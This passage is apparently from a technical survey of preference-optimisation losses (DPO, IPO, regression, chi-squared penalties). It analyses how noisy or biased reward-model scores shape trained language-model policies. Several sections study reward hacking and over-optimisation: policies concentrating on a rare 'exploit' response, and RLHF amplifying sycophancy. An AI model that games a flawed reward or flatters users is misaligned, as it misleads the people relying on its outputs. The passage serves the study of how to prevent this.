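Chen and colleagues tested whether keeping the sizes of the scores helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on responses with explicit ratings. InfoNCA, which keeps them, scored 7.63 on the chat benchmark MT-bench, against 7.38 for DPO trained on all six pairs from each set of four responses. The difference is small, and they did not vary the noise in the ratings.

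Squared regression also has a listwise version, from Sun and colleagues, which subtracts from each score the average of the other scores. When the policy generates the responses during training, the gradient of this loss is the same as that of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. That gradient is linear in the scores, so what follows about noise in squared regression also applies to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out.

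### Fresh noise, averaged over many scorings

Suppose that a judge scores the same two responses again on every pass, each time with new, independent errors of standard deviation s on the two scores. The reported gap g then varies around the true gap g∗ with standard deviation s√2. Over many passes training minimises the average loss, so Δ settles where the average derivative is zero. For each loss, that condition is:

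- squared regression: Δ = average of g = g∗
- soft labels: σ(Δ) = average of σ(g)
- DPO with hard labels: σ(Δ) = probability that g is positive
- IPO: Δ = probability that g is positive, minus ½

Squared regression recovers the true gap, but with soft labels, symmetric noise moves the average label towards one half. This happens because σ flattens out at both ends, so an error that widens a positive gap raises the label by less than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Hard labels change only when the noise reverses the order of the two scores, which for normal noise happens with probability Φ(−g∗/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

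If the true gap is 1 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the judge scores the worse response higher about 24% of the time. The regression target still averages 1. The average soft label falls from 0.731 to 0.675, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.73. The hard labels favour the better response 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

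| Noise on each score | Flip rate | Regression | Soft labels | DPO, hard labels | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.97 | 6.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 24% | 1 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 36% | 1 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

It is a coincidence that hard labels come so close to the right margin at a noise level of 1. The margin would be exact at a noise level of about 1.15, too low with more noise and too high with less. The distortion also depends on the true gap. With the same noise level of 1, a true gap of 3 leads to a margin of about 4.1.

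Being right on average comes with higher variance. After 100 scorings of the pair, the fitted margin would typically miss its long-run value by about 0.14 with regression, 0.11 with soft labels and 0.23 with hard labels. Regression is also the most sensitive to a single large error. If nineteen scorings give a gap of 1 and a twentieth gives 21, the regression target doubles to 2, while the soft-label target rises only to 1.07. Matrenok and colleagues defend the squared loss by arguing that, by the central limit theorem, noise in the target is likely to be normal. That is reasonable for noise made up of many small errors, but less so for a judge that occasionally misreads a response entirely.

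Soft labels also become more sensitive to noise as the scale of the scores rises. Sun and colleagues multiply the score gaps by a constant η before converting them, and tried values from 1 to 100. At η = 10, the pair in the example should have a margin of 10. But the noise is also ten times larger, so most soft labels are close to 0 or 1 and the average label is only 0.76. The margin settles at about 1.1, about a ninth of what it should be. Raising η and β together would leave the target policy unchanged only if the scores had no noise, so a developer can't choose η for its effect on training speed alone.

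The shrinkage is similar with more than two responses. For scores of 1, 2 and 3 with noise of 1 on each, the average softmax changes from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to about 0.12, 0.28 and 0.60. In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1, this would lower the best response's probability in the trained policy from 0.53 to 0.45. The noise moves the policy back towards the reference model, much as a higher temperature would, even though it favours no particular response.

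### Why DPO's margin can grow without limit

In the DPO column, the margin rises as the reward model becomes more reliable and is infinite with no noise, even though the true gap is 1 in every row. DPO infers the size of a gap from how often the labels disagree, which works when the labels come from people who disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as chosen, its labels never disagree, so the target margin is infinite whether the gap is 0.01 or 10.

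Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty does not protect against this. If one response always wins, the optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, whatever β is. The same can happen by chance with human labels. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all prefer it about half the time. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the result as an overconfident model that overfits to the winning response.

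No training run reaches an infinite margin, so a model's final margin depends on when training stops. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in a model with two responses, the rejected response loses probability at a rate proportional to σ(−Δ). As long as that response's probability stays above a given positive level, σ(−Δ) stays above a corresponding positive value. Once Δ is large, σ(−Δ) is close to e^(−Δ), and Δ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the length of training then adds only about 0.7 to Δ, but at β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds between the two responses by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

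A developer who has the scores can avoid the problem by labeling y₁ as preferred with probability σ(g). If the scores are calibrated, DPO's margin then equals the true gap. Using σ(g) directly as a soft label has the same optimum and avoids the noise from sampling labels.

### IPO's fixed margin

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as an answer to this problem. DPO's target depends on the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. Its target policy is proportional to

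π_ref(y|x) exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from the data. In the simplest case there are two equally common responses, and y₁ always wins. It has a win rate of ¾, because half of its comparisons are with itself and count as ties, and y₂ has a win rate of ¼. The margin is the difference, ½. If the reference model is uniform, the policy chooses y₁ with probability σ(1/(2β)), which approaches 50% as β grows.

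Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three possible responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent order among them. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every setting ten times. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every value of β, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large. They deliberately kept the problem tiny and left language models to later work.

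A bounded margin can still be large. In the simplest case, at β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. Even this can be too little. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this factor, a perfect fit to the IPO loss leaves that response more likely. Any method that stays close to a reference model will sometimes leave the rejected response more likely, as will the ideal target with calibrated scores. IPO differs in making the same size of correction for trivial and important preferences. It also limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from its reference value, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

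IPO therefore doesn't recover score gaps from a reward model's labels. If the reward model labels pairs drawn independently from the reference model and always picks the higher-scoring response, a response's win rate is the share of the reference model's responses that it outscores. Matrenok and colleagues substitute this win rate for the score, so their method and IPO have the same target. The win rate also depends on which responses the developer samples, so changing the sampling can change the target even when every score stays the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model.

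### When the error does not average out

The calculations for fresh noise assumed that the judge scores each pair many times, but developers often score a data set once and save the result. Fisch and colleagues count this as an advantage of distillation, since it makes training nearly as simple as DPO. However, a random error in a saved score stays the same on every pass over the data, so it affects training as a fixed error would.

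If the model is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, each loss now reaches its target for the pair's single recorded gap. Squared regression and soft labels both set Δ equal to the recorded gap g, including its error, since σ(Δ) = σ(g) only when Δ = g. The shrinkage towards one half disappears because it came from averaging several labels for the same pair, and each pair now has only one. At β = 0.1, a typical error of 1.4 in the gap then multiplies the odds between the two responses by e¹⁴, or more than a million. With hard labels, about 24% of pairs with a true gap of 1 would have an infinite margin in the wrong direction. IPO would give those pairs a margin of −½.

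Fisch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO. If each response appears in only one labelled pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response, the margin goes to infinity on every pair. Changing β can slow this but not prevent it. The optimum also leaves the chosen responses almost unconstrained, so a policy can minimise the loss by giving every rejected response zero probability and each chosen one barely more, with nearly all the rest on text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues also show that, in a toy model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards sequences that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

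Language models do not have a separate parameter for each response, but they have billions of parameters and usually see only one or a few labels per pair. Fisch and colleagues argue that this brings the theorem closer to practice than it first appears. A real model absorbs less noise the more it treats similar pairs alike. If it can't distinguish between a thousand pairs, it has to give them all the same margin, so their independent errors average out as if they were repeated scorings of one pair, and the earlier table applies. Stopping training early can have a similar effect if the model learns shared patterns before it memorises single pairs. Neither helps with systematic bias, because an error that varies with response length, for example, is itself a shared pattern.

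A separate reward model can do some of this averaging before the policy is trained. Azar and colleagues suggest that the classical pipeline overfits less than DPO because, in practice, reward models underfit labels that would imply infinite rewards, and the resulting finite scores keep the policy closer to the reference. Distillation keeps this benefit because its reward model's scores are also finite. But the policy also learns the reward model's errors, so Fisch and colleagues tested a version with several reward models.

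Repeated rounds of training reduce independent errors relative to the true score gap, but not fixed errors. Suppose the same pair comes up in ten rounds of REBEL, with a new scoring and an exact fit each time. Over the ten rounds, the contributions of the true gap and of any fixed error both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

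Even fresh noise can become bias if the developer uses the scores to choose which pairs to train on. This happens when the top-scoring response is paired with a random other one, as Sun and colleagues did. If four responses are equally good and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.03 above the true value on average, and the other three about 0.34 below it. Squared regression on those scores would have an average target of 1.37, although the true gap is zero. Scoring the selected pair again and using only the new scores as the target would remove this bias.

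## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Repeated scoring averages out noise that varies each time a response is scored, but a reward model that overrates a particular response does so every time. The score can be written as r = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the fixed error. The effect of X on training depends on how large it gets and on which responses the reward model overrates.

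### From the error to the target

Putting V + X into the formula for the target splits the exponential in two:

π_ref(y|x) exp((V + X)/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

This expression without its last factor is the correct target before normalisation. The error therefore multiplies each probability in the correct target by exp(X/β), and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

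Suppose every reward score is within e points of the correct value. The errors then multiply each response's weight by a factor between exp(−e/β) and exp(e/β), and they change the normalizing total by a factor in the same range. Any probability can therefore change by a factor of at most exp(2e/β). For errors of up to half a point, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A rare response comes close to the limit if the reward model overrates it by half a point and underrates everything else by half a point. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the scores themselves. If they lie between −B and B, the target stays within a factor of exp(2B/β) of the reference model.

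Reward errors can change a policy's probabilities greatly while lowering its penalised objective only slightly. If each score is off by at most e, the penalised objective of any policy changes by at most e, so the policy that looks best under the wrong scores is at most 2e worse than the true best policy. At high temperatures (large β), Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter limit of e²/(2β). With e = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.125 points at β = 1 and 1 point at β = 0.1.

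For example, suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and one is truly better by 0.8 points. If the reward model underrates the better response by 0.5 and overrates the other by 0.5, the worse response scores 0.2 points higher.

| β | Correct probability of the better response | Probability with the error | Loss in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 12% | 0.67 |

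At the lower temperature, the policy almost never produces the better response, but it loses less than a point of true reward because errors of this size can only reverse the order of responses whose true rewards are within a point of each other.

### Errors unrelated to true value

If the errors X are unbounded but independent of the true value V among the reference model's responses, good and bad responses have the same average of exp(X/β). If that average is finite, it cancels in the normalisation, and the target contains the same mix of true values as it would with perfect scores.

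Reward errors increase the KL divergence without increasing the gain in true value. If V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations s_V and s_X, the earlier formulas give a gain in true value of s_V²/β and a KL divergence of (s_V² + s_X²)/(2β²). The s_X²/(2β²) term comes only from favoring responses whose errors raise their scores. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* proves that, for jointly normal scores, this term is also the KL divergence between the correct target and the actual one, in either direction.

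For a fixed KL budget K, the gain in true value is

ρ · s_V · √(2K), where ρ = s_V / √(s_V² + s_X²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the true value. If the error has the same standard deviation as the true value, ρ is 0.71 and the gain at a given KL divergence is 29% smaller. If the error's standard deviation is twice as large, the gain is 55% smaller.

With β fixed, such errors would not lower the policy's true value, but they would increase its divergence from the reference model. When s_X = s_V, the extra divergence cancels the whole gain in the penalised objective, so the trained policy is no better than the reference model by that measure. Doubling β would recover half of what perfect scores would have gained.

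### Rare, very large errors

This argument needs the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when it isn't. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

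| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean. | Some policies have an arbitrarily high mean score and almost no KL divergence from the reference. |
| In addition, the true value is light-tailed. | As their KL divergence approaches zero, such policies gain no true value over the reference. |
| V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. | As β approaches zero, the mean true value of the optimal policy grows without limit. |

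The first result works by making a few extreme responses slightly more common. Suppose that scores exceed t with probability t^(−3). A policy can add about 15 points to the mean by raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can add the same 15 points with only 0.0024 nats by raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to 0.01%. This fails with a normal distribution, because the probability of a score above t falls so fast that the KL divergence needed for a given gain rises with t. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the text so far determines the state and the score depends only on the finished response.

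Unlike the first two results, the third requires independence, though the formal statement of the theorem omits this assumption. It also needs slightly thinner tails than the theorem assumes. An exponential tail counts as light, but if the error X has such a tail, the average of exp(X/β) becomes infinite at low temperatures and no optimal policy exists.

The first result describes only some of the high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. They consider the failure more likely when a developer caps the KL divergence or holds it at a set value by adjusting β. The failure can also occur without a KL penalty. If a developer keeps only the responses that score above a threshold, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the mean true value of those responses returns to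 the reference level as the threshold rises.

Real reward models score texts of limited length, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a single extreme error can have much the same effect. At β = 1, a response with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model gets more than 99.99% of the target distribution's probability if it scores 30 points above everything else.

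Kwa and colleagues looked for such extremes in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 short responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests did not settle whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model.

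Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because two heavy tails would have to cancel for their sum to look light. The evidence comes from only two reward models, and the search could reach only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Still, the first failure looks unlikely for reward models of that kind, so independence is the more doubtful assumption.

### Errors that depend on true value

It might seem enough for the reward model to be right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Where V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2; elsewhere there is no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. At β = 1, the mean true value of the target is 0.46, compared with 1 for perfect scores. As β falls to zero it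 approaches 1, while perfect scores would raise it without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0 for selection above a threshold, but it is 1 there too, since responses with V near 1 need less luck.)

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the reward model's scores keep rising. Their theorem rules out over-optimisation when errors are independent and light-tailed, but earlier experiments had found it with ordinary reward models.

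*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models error in the reward score with a spurious feature. The score is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true probability that a response is acceptable, s is a feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. Training multiplies the share of responses at each level of q by exp(αq/β) and by the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among responses at that level. If s is independent of q, the second factor is the same at every level and cancels out. If s depends on q, the second factor can outweigh the first.

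Gans illustrates this with three possible responses and α = 0.6:

| Response | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference model, 74.3% of responses are acceptable, and the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. A developer who checked the reward model on ordinary samples would therefore judge it to be good. But the exploit has the highest score by 0.02 points, so the target concentrates on it as β approaches zero, and the share of acceptable responses falls to 40%.

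Gans considers only this limit. The target formula also gives the path to it:

| β | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| No training | 74% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.035 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 55% |
| Approaching 0 | 40% |

Training first replaces ordinary responses with good ones, then good ones with the exploit. Training does net harm only below a temperature of about 0.008. The threshold is this low because the exploit's reward score is only slightly higher than the good response's. If that gap were ten times as large, the ratio between the exploit and the good response would be the same at ten times the temperature.

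If V and the score were jointly normal, this reversal could not happen. The gain in true value would be their covariance divided by β, so a positively correlated score would help at every β. The harm comes from the few highest-scoring responses, which barely affect a correlation measured on ordinary samples.

Changing the temperature β can also reverse the direction of a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example that compares the average of exp(r/β) in two groups of responses. Suppose every sycophantic response scores 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 10. Above a temperature of about 2.6, training makes sycophancy more common. Below it, the rare high scores dominate and sycophancy becomes less common. Testing a reward model at one temperature therefore doesn't establish the direction of its bias at another.

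The paper's correction for sycophancy subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of each sycophantic response. But removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues construct an example with three normally distributed features, one real and two spurious, all of which raise the reward model's score. If the spurious features are negatively correlated under the reference model, increasing one limits the other. Removing the reward for the first spurious feature therefore moves the policy further towards the second, even though the reward model's weight on the second hasn't changed.

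### A penalty on large probability ratios

One reply to these results is that the KL penalty charges too little for making rare responses common. The chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

charges much more. Raising a response from one in a million to 1% costs about 0.08 nats of KL divergence but adds 100 to χ². In the heavy-tailed example, the two ways to gain 15 points cost 0.15 and 0.0024 nats, but their χ² values are about 100,000 and 10 million. The bargain has disappeared.

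Maximising the mean score minus (β/2)χ² gives

π/π_ref = 1 + (r − mean score)/β,

where the mean is over the reference model's responses. (If β is so small that this would be negative for some responses, they get a probability of zero and the rest adjust.) The ratio now rises linearly with the score. Errors of at most e change it by at most 2e/β, or 10 for e = 0.5 and β = 0.1, instead of multiplying it by up to 22,000. The same β does not mean the same strength under the two penalties, but the difference between adding and multiplying remains at any setting.

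As long as no probability reaches zero, the gain in true value V is the covariance between V and the score under the reference model, divided by β. A positive correlation is therefore enough for some improvement, without independence or normality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty guarantees an improvement in true reward. It applies the penalty to how often a policy takes each action in each state, which for a single scored response is the response distribution. In several environments designed to elicit reward hacking, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its coefficient than a KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward.

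*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KL penalty and adds the chi-squared penalty to it. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). When a response has become much more likely than it was under the reference model, the ratio outweighs its logarithm, so raising the probability further requires a much larger score gap. The logarithm dominates for responses that have become rare and keeps their probabilities above zero.

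Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match (measured by 1 + χ² for that policy). In earlier theory for DPO and the classical pipeline, which used a simplified linear setting, the number depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Preference data never cover every kind of response, but with χPO a gap does little harm unless the desired policy lies in it. Adding an ordinary imitation loss to DPO, as several papers had proposed, does not give the same guarantee for realistic models.

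This guarantee covers errors caused by too few comparisons. It assumes that the raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward, so it does not cover errors that arise because raters favour long or flattering answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences that fit no single reward.

In Gans's example, acceptance with a pure chi-squared penalty peaks at about 88%, slightly above the 86% with KL. But the exploit still has the highest score, so at a low enough temperature it dominates again and acceptance falls to the same 40%. The penalty lets a developer lower the temperature further before acceptance starts to fall. Other methods try to change the ranking itself by lowering scores where the reward model is uncertain, for instance with an ensemble.

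### A learnt reward model against the true judge

Sun and colleagues measured the harm from a wrong reward model by treating a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the true judge. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on either the judge's scores or those of a second reward model, which had been trained on the judge's labels for 120,000 prompts. They then used the judge to compare each trained model's responses with those of its starting model on 1,024 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

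| Training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online, soft labels, true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, soft labels, learnt reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online, squared regression, true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online, squared regression, learnt reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| Offline DPO, judge's labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline, soft labels, true judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline, squared regression, true judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |

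Online training scores new responses from the current policy, while the offline runs use two saved responses per prompt. The learnt reward model removed most of the improvement at 8 billion parameters and nearly all of it at 70 billion. During training, its scores kept rising while the judge's fell. The table makes these runs look better than they would in practice, because Sun and colleagues used the true judge to choose settings and checkpoints on a separate set of prompts. A developer with only a learnt reward model couldn't do that.

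The choice of loss hardly mattered once the scores were wrong. Soft labels beat squared regression by seven points at 70 billion parameters when the scores came from the true judge, but by only 0.3 points when they came from the learnt reward model. Both losses train the policy to reproduce the score gaps it is given, so neither can correct a reward model that prefers the wrong responses.

DPO did much better than the learnt reward model using the same labels. The reward model's errors in scoring new responses did more harm than any protection it gave the policy by underfitting, a benefit Azar and colleagues had suggested. DPO did not need scores for responses outside its data. The result depends on this reward model, which Sun and colleagues trained in a simple way, and they expect better training to help.

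In the offline runs with correct scores, DPO, soft labels and SimPO performed about equally well. SimPO, which needs no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length, won 71.6% and 79.6%. Squared regression was clearly worse, although its target margin is correct and DPO's is infinite. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, won 65.8% and 68.9%. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

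Online training with the true judge was also more stable with soft labels. The judge's score rose faster and the KL divergence rose more slowly than with squared regression, which broke down partway through the run that Sun and colleagues plotted. Results kept improving when they repeated soft-label training with the latest policy as the reference. After three online rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model won 93.8% of comparisons on a separate set of prompts. The 8-billion-parameter figures in the table average three runs, while each 70-billion-parameter figure comes from one, so small differences in the right-hand column mean little.

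### How much optimisation the comparisons support

If a learnt reward model fails under too much optimisation, the amount of data behind it should help determine how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rule for a simplified setting. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation s, and a share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

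s√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The first limit is the familiar limit on the gain from a given KL divergence. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Extra divergence stops helping once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

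To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on its labels. The training data had up to 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed reference model. They either picked the response with the highest learnt score among N samples or reweighted all 8,192 by exp(r/β), which approximates the target distribution. The true reward peaks at some setting of each method, and they tracked how this peak changed with M.

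With the smallest reward model, the peak closely followed the square root of log M. A fit based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the peak's variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Fits based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%, which rules out much faster growth. The larger reward models and the reweighting method gave similar results.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels. They drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, and kept the reversed labels throughout training. The peak still grew at roughly the same rate with M, although the fit was looser, at about 95% for the smallest reward model. One would expect this if the reward model averages errors across similar pairs. Because the noise was random, the experiment didn't test labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

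No policy was trained in these tests, so they measure the effect of the scores separately from that of an imperfect optimiser. They also cover only part of the range of KL divergence that training can reach, because reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Anthropic's training runs reached values approaching 100. The tests would also miss any exploit too rare to appear in 8,192 samples.

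More labels help most if they cover the responses that training will make common. In Gans's example, only one in fifty random samples from the reference model contains the exploit, although the exploit would dominate the outputs of a strongly optimised policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses this problem by selecting which outputs to send to an expensive judge and using the resulting labels to recalibrate a cheaper reward model. It selects the outputs to maximise the quality of the policy trained on the corrected scores.

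### Over-optimisation in DPO and related losses

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Δ), at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the data set at four points during a single pass over the data and again at the end.

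For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a small β, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse soonest. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. IPO's bounded margin seems to have helped, as the analysis of deterministic labels suggests.

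The curve had the same form as in earlier work on separate reward models, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the presence of a peak.

These declines have a different source from those in the online runs of Sun and colleagues. Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO's loss can be at its minimum with nearly all the probability on text outside the data. This can happen even when conflicting labels make the target margin finite. Suppose there are three responses, the reference model is uniform, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, whether each has 50% or each has 0.5% and the remaining 99% goes to C, which nobody has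 rated. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs predicted the win rate. A falling probability for the chosen responses did not reliably indicate over-optimisation either, because win rates initially improved as it fell and declined only after it had fallen further. Length was one of the features that the models exploited, especially the smallest model, but correcting for it did not prevent over-optimisation.

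Later variants have reduced the decline. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), which adapts the target margin to each pair, performance still fell as the KL divergence grew, but only modestly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that adjusting β for each pair gives higher peak performance than DPO, and a better trade-off between performance and divergence than updating the reference model during training. Both results come from ordinary preference data, where the true reward is unknown, so they can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of how little the loss constrains the model outside the data. The largest model in the summarisation study also had only 6.9 billion parameters.

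## Whether the reference model protects against wrong scores

Many developers expect the reference model to limit the damage from a bad reward model, because it keeps the policy close to text like the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual view that reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores it doesn't deserve, worsens as the policy drifts away from that data. According to Lambert, a penalty on the KL distance to a reference policy is the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. But several recent projects in which a rule checks the answers have dropped the penalty because, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it slows training without reliably improving the result.

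### The errors that a KL penalty covers

Part of this expectation has an exact proof. Write the true reward as r − Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended a 2014 result by Ortega and Lee to show that, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ],

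where the minimum runs over all errors that satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

(Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.) The left side is the usual training objective. The right side is the true reward the policy would earn under the worst reward-model errors allowed. So the policy that maximises the penalised score also has the highest worst-case true reward over this set of errors.

The proof is short. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

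E_π[Δ/β − log(π/π_ref)] ≤ log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 0.

No allowed error can therefore lower the policy's expected reward by more than β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The worst allowed error is Δ = β log(π/π_ref), which is the policy's implicit reward. It lowers the expected reward by exactly that much, and it is allowed because the average of π/π_ref under the reference model is 1.

In the first example of two responses, the reference model wrote A 80% of the time and B 20%, their scores were 0 and 2, and β was 1. The trained policy's implicit rewards were −0.82 for A and 1.18 for B. In the worst case, the scores are wrong by exactly these amounts, so both responses have a true reward of 0.82 and B's whole advantage was an error. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, for any optimal policy, the worst-case errors leave every response the policy can produce with the same true reward.

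The condition on Δ requires the reward model to offset its overestimates by underestimating other responses to the same prompt. It also allows large overestimates only for rare responses. The score of a response with probability p under the reference model can be at most β log(1/p) points too high. At β = 0.1, that limit is 0.16 points for a response that the reference model generates one time in five, and 1.4 points for one that it generates one time in a million. A rare response needs only a small offset. If the reward model underrates every other response by 0.01 points, it can overrate the one-in-a-million response by 1.15 points.

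Raising β protects the policy against a larger set of reward errors but lowers the value it is guaranteed to achieve. Brekelmans and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid world, where it gains 5 points for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. With a strong penalty (high β), the agent's policy was robust to large changes in these rewards, but its guaranteed value was lower.

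### What the guarantee leaves out

Most real errors do not satisfy the condition, but subtracting a constant makes them satisfy it. For any error X, this constant is c = β log E_ref[exp(X/β)], and the policy's mean true reward is then at least the penalised objective minus c. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s_X, c is s_X²/(2β). If the true rewards are also normal and independent of the errors, the bound guarantees half of the actual gain in true reward.

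If the error is heavy-tailed, c is infinite and the guarantee provides no protection. With a chi-squared penalty of (β/2)χ², the same argument gives c ≤ E_ref[X] + Var_ref(X)/(2β), so c is finite as long as the error has finite variance under the reference model.

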